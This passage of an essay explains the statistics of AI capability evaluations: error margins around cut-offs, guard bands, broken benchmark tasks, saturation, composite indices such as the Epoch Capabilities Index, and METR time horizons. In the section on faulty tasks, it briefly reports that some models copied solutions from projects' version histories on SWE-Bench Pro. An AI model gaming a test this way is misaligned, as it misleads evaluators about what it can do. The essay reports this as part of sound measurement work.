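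If the variance splits between exercises and runs in the same proportions, running each of the 200 hacking exercises four times would reduce the standard error for the 62% model from 3.4 points to 2.4 and the miss rate from 28% to about 20%. Using those 800 runs on 800 different exercises would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points and the miss rate to about 12%. With unlimited runs of only 200 exercises, about 16% of evaluators would still miss the capability because they happened to pick exercises that were hard for this model.

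Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. In one of his examples, a true/false test, a temperature of zero makes every answer consistent but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In another, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, which would move a model above a 70% cut-off with no change to the model itself.

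A technical report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), addresses the same problem. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it allows for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

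A capability level describes a skill, so generalized accuracy is normally the relevant quantity. Repeating a test on the same exercises makes a level look more stable than it is. If two evaluators each test the 62% model once on the same 200 exercises, then, assuming Miller's proportions, they will agree on its level about 68% of the time, compared with 60% if each uses a fresh set.

Whether to add runs or questions depends on where the variance comes from, which differs between tests. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On the part about the validity of logical arguments, the models were less consistent from run to run on a single question, so repeated runs would help more. On the part about reading simple tables, results varied more from question to question, so additional questions would help more.

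NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which work much like item response theory. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the method offers some ways to check. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that a related kind of model, fitted to five runs of each task, closely followed the results from 80 runs. Such methods reduce the number of runs needed, but they can't make up for missing kinds of exercise. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026.

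These figures all assume that the exercises are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the 200 exercises come in 40 groups of five, with each group set on the same practice machine. A model that solves one exercise on a machine is more likely to solve the other four. If the correlation between results in a group is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard error for the 62% model rises to 5.9 points and the miss rate to 37%, the same as with about 67 independent exercises.

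Using Anthropic's models, Miller measured how much the standard error changes when the calculation allows for related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed (0.46 to 0.51). The correction depends on how similar the related questions are, so an evaluator has to calculate it for each benchmark.

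When the cut-off is another model's score, as in the rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU, that score is uncertain too. Giving both models the same questions helps, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Even so, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, under favourable assumptions. With the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, the smallest difference that an evaluator could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example, a gain of 1.6 points on GPQA-Diamond would have brought Mistral Large up to the cut-off.

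Testing with too few scaffolds can limit precision, just as a fixed set of questions can. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores (from 0 to 1) that reflects lasting differences between models. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the data covered too few scaffolds. A fixed cut-off is more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than a ranking is, because a scaffold that adds five points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but can move several models up a level.

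### Guard bands

An evaluator who worries more about misses than false alarms can lower the cut-off by a multiple of the standard error. A common choice is 1.645, because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard errors below its centre. With a cut-off of 60% on 200 exercises, this margin is 5.7 points, so the evaluator assigns the higher level from 54.3% upwards. The evaluator then misses a model with a true rate of 60% in 5% of tests instead of 50%.

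The table shows the effect on models with different true rates, each tested once on 200 independent exercises:

| True rate | Chance of higher level, cut-off 60% | Chance that two tests agree | Chance of higher level, cut-off 54.3% | Chance that two tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | over 99% | 11% | 80% |
| 55% | 8% | 86% | 58% | 51% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 62% | 72% | 60% | 99% | 98% |
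| 65% | 93% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

The miss rate for the 62% model falls from 28% to about 1%. But a model with a true rate of 55%, which lacks the capability, gets the higher level 58% of the time instead of 8%. The guard band moves the unstable region down from models near 60% to models near 54%, where a wrong level does less harm, but it doesn't make levels more stable overall.

More exercises reduce both kinds of error. With 2,000 exercises, a margin of 1.645 standard errors is only 1.8 points. The evaluator would then almost never miss the 62% model and would wrongly give the higher level to the 55% model in about 0.2% of tests. A guard band therefore partly substitutes for exercises that the evaluator could not run.

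The right margin depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, a 10% probability that the model has the capability is enough to assign the higher level. Suppose the evaluator thought all true rates around the cut-off equally likely before the test. A score 1.28 standard errors below the cut-off then leaves a 10% probability that the true rate is above it, so the margin should be 1.28 standard errors, or 4.4 points on 200 exercises. If a miss is ninety-nine times as bad, the margin should be 2.33 standard errors, or 8.1 points. The conventional margin of 1.645 standard errors implies that a miss is nineteen times as bad. If the developer thinks the two errors are equally bad, the margin should be zero.

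If a false alarm would block a release, the developer may do better to use a wide margin to trigger more exercises and a narrower one for the final decision. The margin should also reflect earlier evidence, since a model whose predecessor scored 59% is more likely to be over 60% than one whose predecessor scored 40%.

A guard band can also add caution that the cut-off already includes. In the earlier example with novice attackers, the 50% cut-off already accounts for a miss being more harmful than a false alarm. It was also set using measured scores, so it allows for measurement error as long as later tests are as precise as the ones used to set it. Lowering it again would make the developer more cautious than it had decided to be.

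### What ten runs can settle

Long tests of autonomous hacking often involve very few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 95% intervals here are calculated from AISI's counts:

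| Model | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals use exact binomial probabilities because the bell curve is a poor approximation for so few runs. If a model failed all ten attempts, the simple formula would give a standard error of zero, as though failure were certain. The exact interval for its success rate would extend up to 31%.

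Suppose a framework placed its cut-off at a 50% completion rate. The newer checkpoint would be above it and the other two models below, but all three intervals include 50%. A model with a true rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The rise from three completions to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The results on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence, because the earlier checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

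Ten runs are more informative if the level depends on whether the model can complete the attack at all. One success shows that it can, and someone who can pick the best of several runs needs only one. Ten failures would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because the true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

Estimating a completion rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 96 attempts could use almost 10 billion. AISI also gets more information from each attempt by reporting the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the earlier checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But the steps within an attempt are related, so ten attempts of 32 steps each provide far fewer than 320 independent observations. All ten attempts also used the same simulated network, and even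 a thousand more on it would not show how much the result depended on that network's particular weaknesses.

Evaluators can save runs by stopping early when a result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a program that keeps testing until the interval around a model's estimated performance is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. One of these evaluations had 200 questions with ten runs each, according to *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the program. Savings will be smaller when the evaluator could plan only a few runs. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what a safety test is meant to detect.

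How narrow an interval needs to be to decide a level should depend on the score's distance from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 60%, an interval of 20% to 40% settles the level, but a much narrower interval of 55% to 63% does not. The evaluator also has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because testing until the score reaches the preferred side of the cut-off and then stopping will produce the preferred level too often.

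### Faulty tasks

A standard error measures only how much the score would vary if the evaluator repeated the test. Suppose that 20 of the 200 hacking exercises are broken, so that no solution counts as correct. A model that solves 62% of the sound exercises then has an expected score of 55.8%. The evaluator wrongly places it below the 60% cut-off about 90% of the time, and still does so about 32% of the time with the guard band. If the test grows to 2,000 exercises and a tenth are still broken, the model almost always gets the wrong level. The guard band no longer helps much, because it shrinks with the standard error while the bias stays at 6.2 points.

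Faults on this scale have turned up in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software and uses automated tests to judge each fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a subset of tasks taken from an older benchmark and checked by people for such faults. OpenAI developed it as part of its Preparedness Framework, in which autonomous software engineering was a key component of the Medium risk level for model autonomy.

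In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. The benchmark has 500 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so OpenAI audited 138 and found faults in about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The actual maximum is less certain, because models sometimes passed these tasks.

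OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, but by July it had withdrawn that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the estimate covers the 731 public tasks, so about 220 of them would be broken.

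FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, needed similar repairs. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, so even if all of them are free of mistakes, the standard error at a 60% success rate would be about 7.5 percentage points.

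The published percentages have different denominators:

| Benchmark | Share with faults | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 59.4% | the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited because models often failed them |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | all 500 tasks, counting only the faults found in those 138 |
| SWE-bench Verified | roughly 5% to 10% | all 500 tasks, in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI |
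| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | the 731 public tasks, in OpenAI's estimate |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 15% to 24% | the full set, in an independent audit |
| FrontierMath | 42% | all problems, in Epoch AI's corrections |

Different definitions of a fault probably account for some of the disagreement. Epoch AI noted that a looser criterion, or one that relied more on the conventions of each software project, would bring its estimate for SWE-bench Verified closer to 5%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, counted tasks that were unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests too narrow. Some tests accepted a solution only if it used the exact class names of the original program.

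Faults in a benchmark can also make a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI points out that a program may pass the tests but contain new bugs that the tests don't cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Averaging several benchmarks would not remove such an error if they all shared it.

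Once an evaluator knows which tasks are broken, dropping them removes the bias of 6.2 points and, with 180 sound exercises left out of 200, raises the standard error for the 62% model only from 3.4 points to 3.6. Finding the broken tasks is harder, and the choice of tasks to audit can create a new bias. An audit of tasks that models often fail, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find faults that lower scores. If the evaluator removes only those, the faults that raise scores remain, and the corrected score will tend to be too high. Auditing a random sample of solved and failed tasks would show the balance between the two kinds of fault.

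## Changing the set of tests

Evaluators often make larger changes to a test than removing broken tasks. They replace a benchmark when the best models all do about equally well on it, add benchmarks for skills that the old ones didn't cover, and change how much each one counts. After any of these changes, a score of 60 means something different, so a cut-off of 60 may put the same model at a different level.

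### When a benchmark stops separating models

A common reason for replacing a benchmark is saturation, which means that the test no longer tells the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best, and compared it with the standard error of that gap:

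saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index rises from near 0 to near 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9, its threshold for very high saturation.

These counts depend heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers replaced the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root, so a benchmark with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a benchmark and the fifth best 88% (invented numbers):

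| Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Saturation index | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (the usual formula) | 2.1 points | 0.03 | low |
| 20 (the study's choice) | 9.5 points | 0.84 | high |
| 1 (ignoring size) | 42 points | 0.99 | very high |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own data. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their grade under the usual formula, and 23.3% did with size ignored. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring grade, and the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (correlations of 0.92 and 0.88). The usual formula would lower every index, so the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated is less reliable than the ranking. Saturation grades are unstable for the same reason as capability grades.

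Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant on its own. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those over 60 months old. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 had secret questions, too few to show much. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index.

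A saturated benchmark can still be used with a cut-off well below the top scores. If the five best models score between 88% and 92%, the test can't rank them reliably, but all five are clearly above a cut-off of 60%. Saturation is a problem when the cut-off lies among the best models' scores, as it does under a rule that compares each new model with the frontier. It also matters when the benchmark is part of an average, because it then adds almost the same amount to every strong model's score.

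### Turning many scores into one

The simplest way to combine the results of a test battery is to take a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averages nine tests, with a quarter of the weight on each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company chooses the weights, and anyone can see and dispute them.

The JRC's proposed battery uses principal component analysis, which derives the tests' weights from the models' scores. The weights depend on which models are in the sample, so adding new models can change an old model's total even if the tests stay the same.

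Both methods work best when every model has taken every test, which is rarely true of models released years apart. Item response theory does not need a complete table of scores because it estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 make it possible to compare tests 1 and 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a full table.

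### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index rests on one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves away from that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles):

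| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steep benchmark separates models well only if their capability is close to its difficulty. The shallow one separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

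Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. WeirdML alone would put its capability at 150, and ARC-AGI alone would put it at 145. If both tests are equally noisy, the fit gives ARC-AGI about seven times as much weight because its curve is steeper, so a given error in the score corresponds to a smaller error in capability. This ratio of weights is roughly the square of the ratio of the slopes. Nobody chose it, and it would be hard to guess from the benchmarks' names. The combined estimate is therefore about 145.6, rather than the simple average of 147.5.

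The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and reports a 90% interval for each model's overall score. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

### Why old scores move

Epoch AI warns that a model's index value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, because the fit is joint. In the example, suppose newer models take ARC-AGI and do better than their other results would predict. The fit may then lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty from 145.4 to 143.4. The earlier model's 48% would now correspond to a capability of 143, and its combined estimate would drop from about 145.6 to 143.9. If the cut-off were 145, the model would go down a level without being retested. A real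 model has at least four scores, so a change to one benchmark would usually have a smaller effect.

Revisions of this kind may tend to be downward. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far and most of the scores are on the flat bottom part of the curve. As stronger models arrive, the estimated difficulty should fall, and so should the estimated capability of earlier models that had done well on those benchmarks.

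The choice of scale can also move scores. After each fit, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Suppose that, before this rescaling, the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.00, GPT-5 at 2.00 and a third model at 2.85. The third model's score is then 130 + 20 × 1.85, or 167. If a new benchmark raises GPT-5's estimate to 2.05 and leaves the other two unchanged, the third model's score falls to 130 + 20 × 1.85/1.05, or about 165. It would no longer meet a cut-off of 166. The two anchor models have no error margin on this scale because their scores are fixed, so uncertainty about them appears in the other models' scores.

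Regrouping the same questions can change the ECI, because it uses one overall score per benchmark rather than the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice.

A regulator could prevent these shifts by freezing the fit, so that the old benchmarks keep their difficulties and slopes and only new models get new estimates. But this would also preserve any mistakes in the first fit. Alternatively, the regulator could accept each new fit and recalculate the cut-off every time, for example by tying it to a named model.

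### The same model on two versions of an index

A model's weighted average score stays fixed until the publisher changes the tests, and then it can change abruptly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on version 4.3. If a framework had set its cut-off at 60 under the earlier version and kept it, Astra would have dropped a level that month even though the model had not changed.

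The highest score on the index has risen and fallen across revisions. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced some older tests. By August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, the leading score on version 4.3 was 53. Astra later scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which lists tests that match those in version 5.

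Subtracting a fixed number from the old cut-off would not solve the problem, because models' scores fell by different amounts. Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points, from 63 to 51, while Astra fell 8, which moved Opus 5 from ahead of Astra on version 4.1.1 to behind it on version 4.3. If the cut-off had been set at Opus 5's score on each version, Astra would have missed it on the earlier version and met it on the later one. No conversion table that turns higher old scores into higher new scores could reproduce this change in order, because such a table never changes which model ranks higher.

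The gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also changed. An early Artificial Analysis assessment, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described the two as similar on the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was new in that version and tests command-line work, contributed 1.9 of the six points, because Astra led by 19.2 points on it and it makes up 10% of the index. A fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, weighted at 5%, contributed about two more. Whether those two points should count towards a capability level depends on what the level covers. Fewer false answers probably matter more to someone following laboratory instructions than to a hacker, who can run a program to see whether it works.

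Small revisions can also matter. Version 4.1.1 updated one test and changed which AI models grade three other tests. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, enough to carry a model over a nearby cut-off. Readers could not detect this change from the index's name or category weights. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes profiles of language models based on the index, records the date of each set of scores because a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

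### Linking an old cut-off to a new test

Linking places scores from different tests on one scale, so that a cut-off represents the same capability level when the test changes. The simplest method uses a reference model scored on both the old battery and the new one.

Suppose a battery has two tests, and a framework sets the cut-off at a reference model's average score. The reference model scores 70 and 50, so the cut-off is 60. The evaluator then replaces the second test with a harder one. The reference model scores 30 on it, so its average and the cut-off both fall to 50. A candidate model scored 80 and 40 on the old battery and scores 80 and 24 on the new one. Its averages are 60 and 52, so it passes both times. If the evaluator had kept the cut-off at 60, the candidate would have failed the new battery only because the second test was harder.

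Linking works less well for a candidate with different strengths. The table adds one that scored 60 on both of the old tests:

| Model | Old scores | Old average | New scores | New average | Against the linked cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 and 50 | 60 | 70 and 30 | 50 | sets it at 60, then 50 |
| Uneven candidate | 80 and 40 | 60 | 80 and 24 | 52 | passes both times |
| Even candidate | 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 and 36 | 48 | passes, then fails |

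With the harder test, each model's score on the second test falls by two fifths. The even candidate loses most because its average depends most on that test. All three models had the same average before, so a framework that used the even candidate as its reference would have moved the cut-off to 48, and one that used the uneven candidate would have moved it to 52. This spread roughly measures how much the linked cut-off depends on the choice of reference. An evaluator can calculate it by linking with several models with different strengths, and should worry if a new model's score falls inside it.

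The reference model's scores also have sampling error. If the old and new second tests each have 200 independent questions, the 10-point shift in the cut-off has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Running more reference models on the same questions would not remove all of this error, because questions that happened to be unusually hard would lower every model's score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a large linking exercise that uses every model with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so it depends much less on any single model. But it assumes that one number describes how capable a model is, and the example of the uneven and even candidates shows what can go wrong when that assumption is false.

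### One capability or many

Ho and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing actual scores with those their equation predicted. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second component that he named "Claudiness", representing strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

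In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reported a more formal test of whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with many steps, measure anything that other benchmarks do not. The data, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covered 421 configurations (a model at one setting of reasoning effort) and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Zhu set four hypotheses and the standard for passing each before the analysis.

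One of the tests used factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which here shows how many benchmarks' worth of variation it accounts for, out of 12. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79% of the total. Zhu kept a further factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded what random data of the same size would usually produce. For a second factor, that threshold was 1.57, and the actual eigenvalue was 0.91. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but the rule fixed in advance did not justify extracting more than one.

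Much of the dominant factor reflects progress over time, since a model's release date accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Zhu therefore also removed the part of every score that release date could predict, and a single factor still remained by the same rule. In the three-factor extraction, removing the effect of release date lowered the dominant factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

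In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11, using either a single average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the single average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This suggests that the battery contains useful information that a single index leaves out.

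The tests give different results because they require different amounts of evidence. The structural test detects a second factor only if it is strong enough to stand out from noise, which is hard with 96 configurations. The predictive test requires only that extra factors reduce errors by a small but consistent amount. A weak second factor can therefore fail the structural test and pass the predictive one without either result being wrong.

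The predictive result held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more than for the economic ones, so the extra information is not specific to economic work. The result also does not show that academic tests alone could predict economic performance, because three economic benchmarks remained in the data whenever Zhu hid the fourth.

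For a capability level, the size of the errors matters more than the number of factors. The typical error in predicting an economic score was 0.47 standard deviations with a single average and 0.43 with three factors. Suppose the average predicts that a model will score 0.47 standard deviations above a cut-off on one of these benchmarks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 16% chance of being below the cut-off. If three factors gave the same prediction, the chance would be 14%. Giving the model the actual test would help much more than adding factors.

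Specialised models strengthen the case for direct testing. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that are not in the general one. It would be a better basis for a framework that covers hacking, because a model with an ordinary general score may still be unusually good at hacking.

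A battery may also contain no questions about the relevant capability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. On average, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the Code concerned the tendency to hallucinate. The six benchmarks were mostly general question-and-answer tests, including MMLU, and the study excluded coding tests. Averaging more tests like these would not fill the gaps, though newer tests in which a model acts on a computer might fill some of them.

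### Scales without a natural unit

Another objection to every index of this kind is that capability has no natural unit. Nobody has shown that going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is as large an improvement in capability as going from 80% to 90%. Changing the spacing of the scale might therefore change which models pass.

Rescaling the scores on a single test can't change which models are above a cut-off, as long as the rescaling keeps the scores in order and the evaluator rescales the cut-off too. For example, if an evaluator replaces percentages with log-odds, a cut-off of 60% becomes 0.41. The models that scored above 60% are the same ones that score above 0.41.

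An average of test scores has no such protection. The table compares three ways of averaging two scores, all using the reference model from the linking example as the cut-off. The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, gives the same results as averaging their logarithms.

| Model | Scores | Ordinary average | Average log-odds | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 and 50 | 60 | 0.42 | 59.2 |
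| Candidate A | 80 and 40 | 60 (passes) | 0.49 (passes) | 56.6 (fails) |
| Candidate B | 97 and 21 | 59 (fails) | 1.08 (passes) | 45.1 (fails) |

All three methods rank models in the same order on any single test. Their overall results differ because each weighs a gain on one test against a loss on another differently. Log-odds treat the step from 70% to 97% as very large, so candidate B's strength on the first test makes up for its weakness on the second. The geometric mean penalises a low score on either test. An evaluator who picks an average therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how far strength in one skill can compensate for weakness in another.

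The Artificial Analysis index makes one of these exchange rates explicit. AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs, rather than percentages. To include a rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides the result by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 90 Elo points adds about 0.7 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that to about 1.4. The company says it may update these constants as models improve, which would change the exchange rate.

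The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index come partly from convention and partly from its equation. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on their original scale and scores 150 on the published one. Changing the scale doesn't affect which models pass a cut-off, as long as the cut-off is converted to the new scale.

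The shape of the curve is a stronger assumption. On every benchmark, the equation treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well but space the models differently. It could even change the ranking of models that took different tests, because the curve also determines how a score on one test converts to a score on another.

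The objection is therefore less damaging for capability levels than for claims about the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither scale can establish whether AI progress is speeding up. A cut-off needs only one point on the scale, and evaluators can justify that point without knowing whether the next ten points represent as large a gain in capability as the last ten.

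A guard band of two points may be cautious on one part of the scale and negligible on another. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating the margin as a probability that the model's true score is above the cut-off, which stays the same under any rescaling that keeps scores in order.

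## How task-length estimates move with the analysis

Human working time is a more natural unit of capability than an index score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders have analysed the same model attempts in many ways. Comparing their results shows how much the estimates depend on the analysis.

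### From human times to a success curve

The test battery that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to try the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, its length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without usable times, METR relies mainly on estimates by people who know the field. In their re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have lengths estimated by an expert.

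A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task time rises. It resembles the item response models behind capability indices, except that human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

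horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

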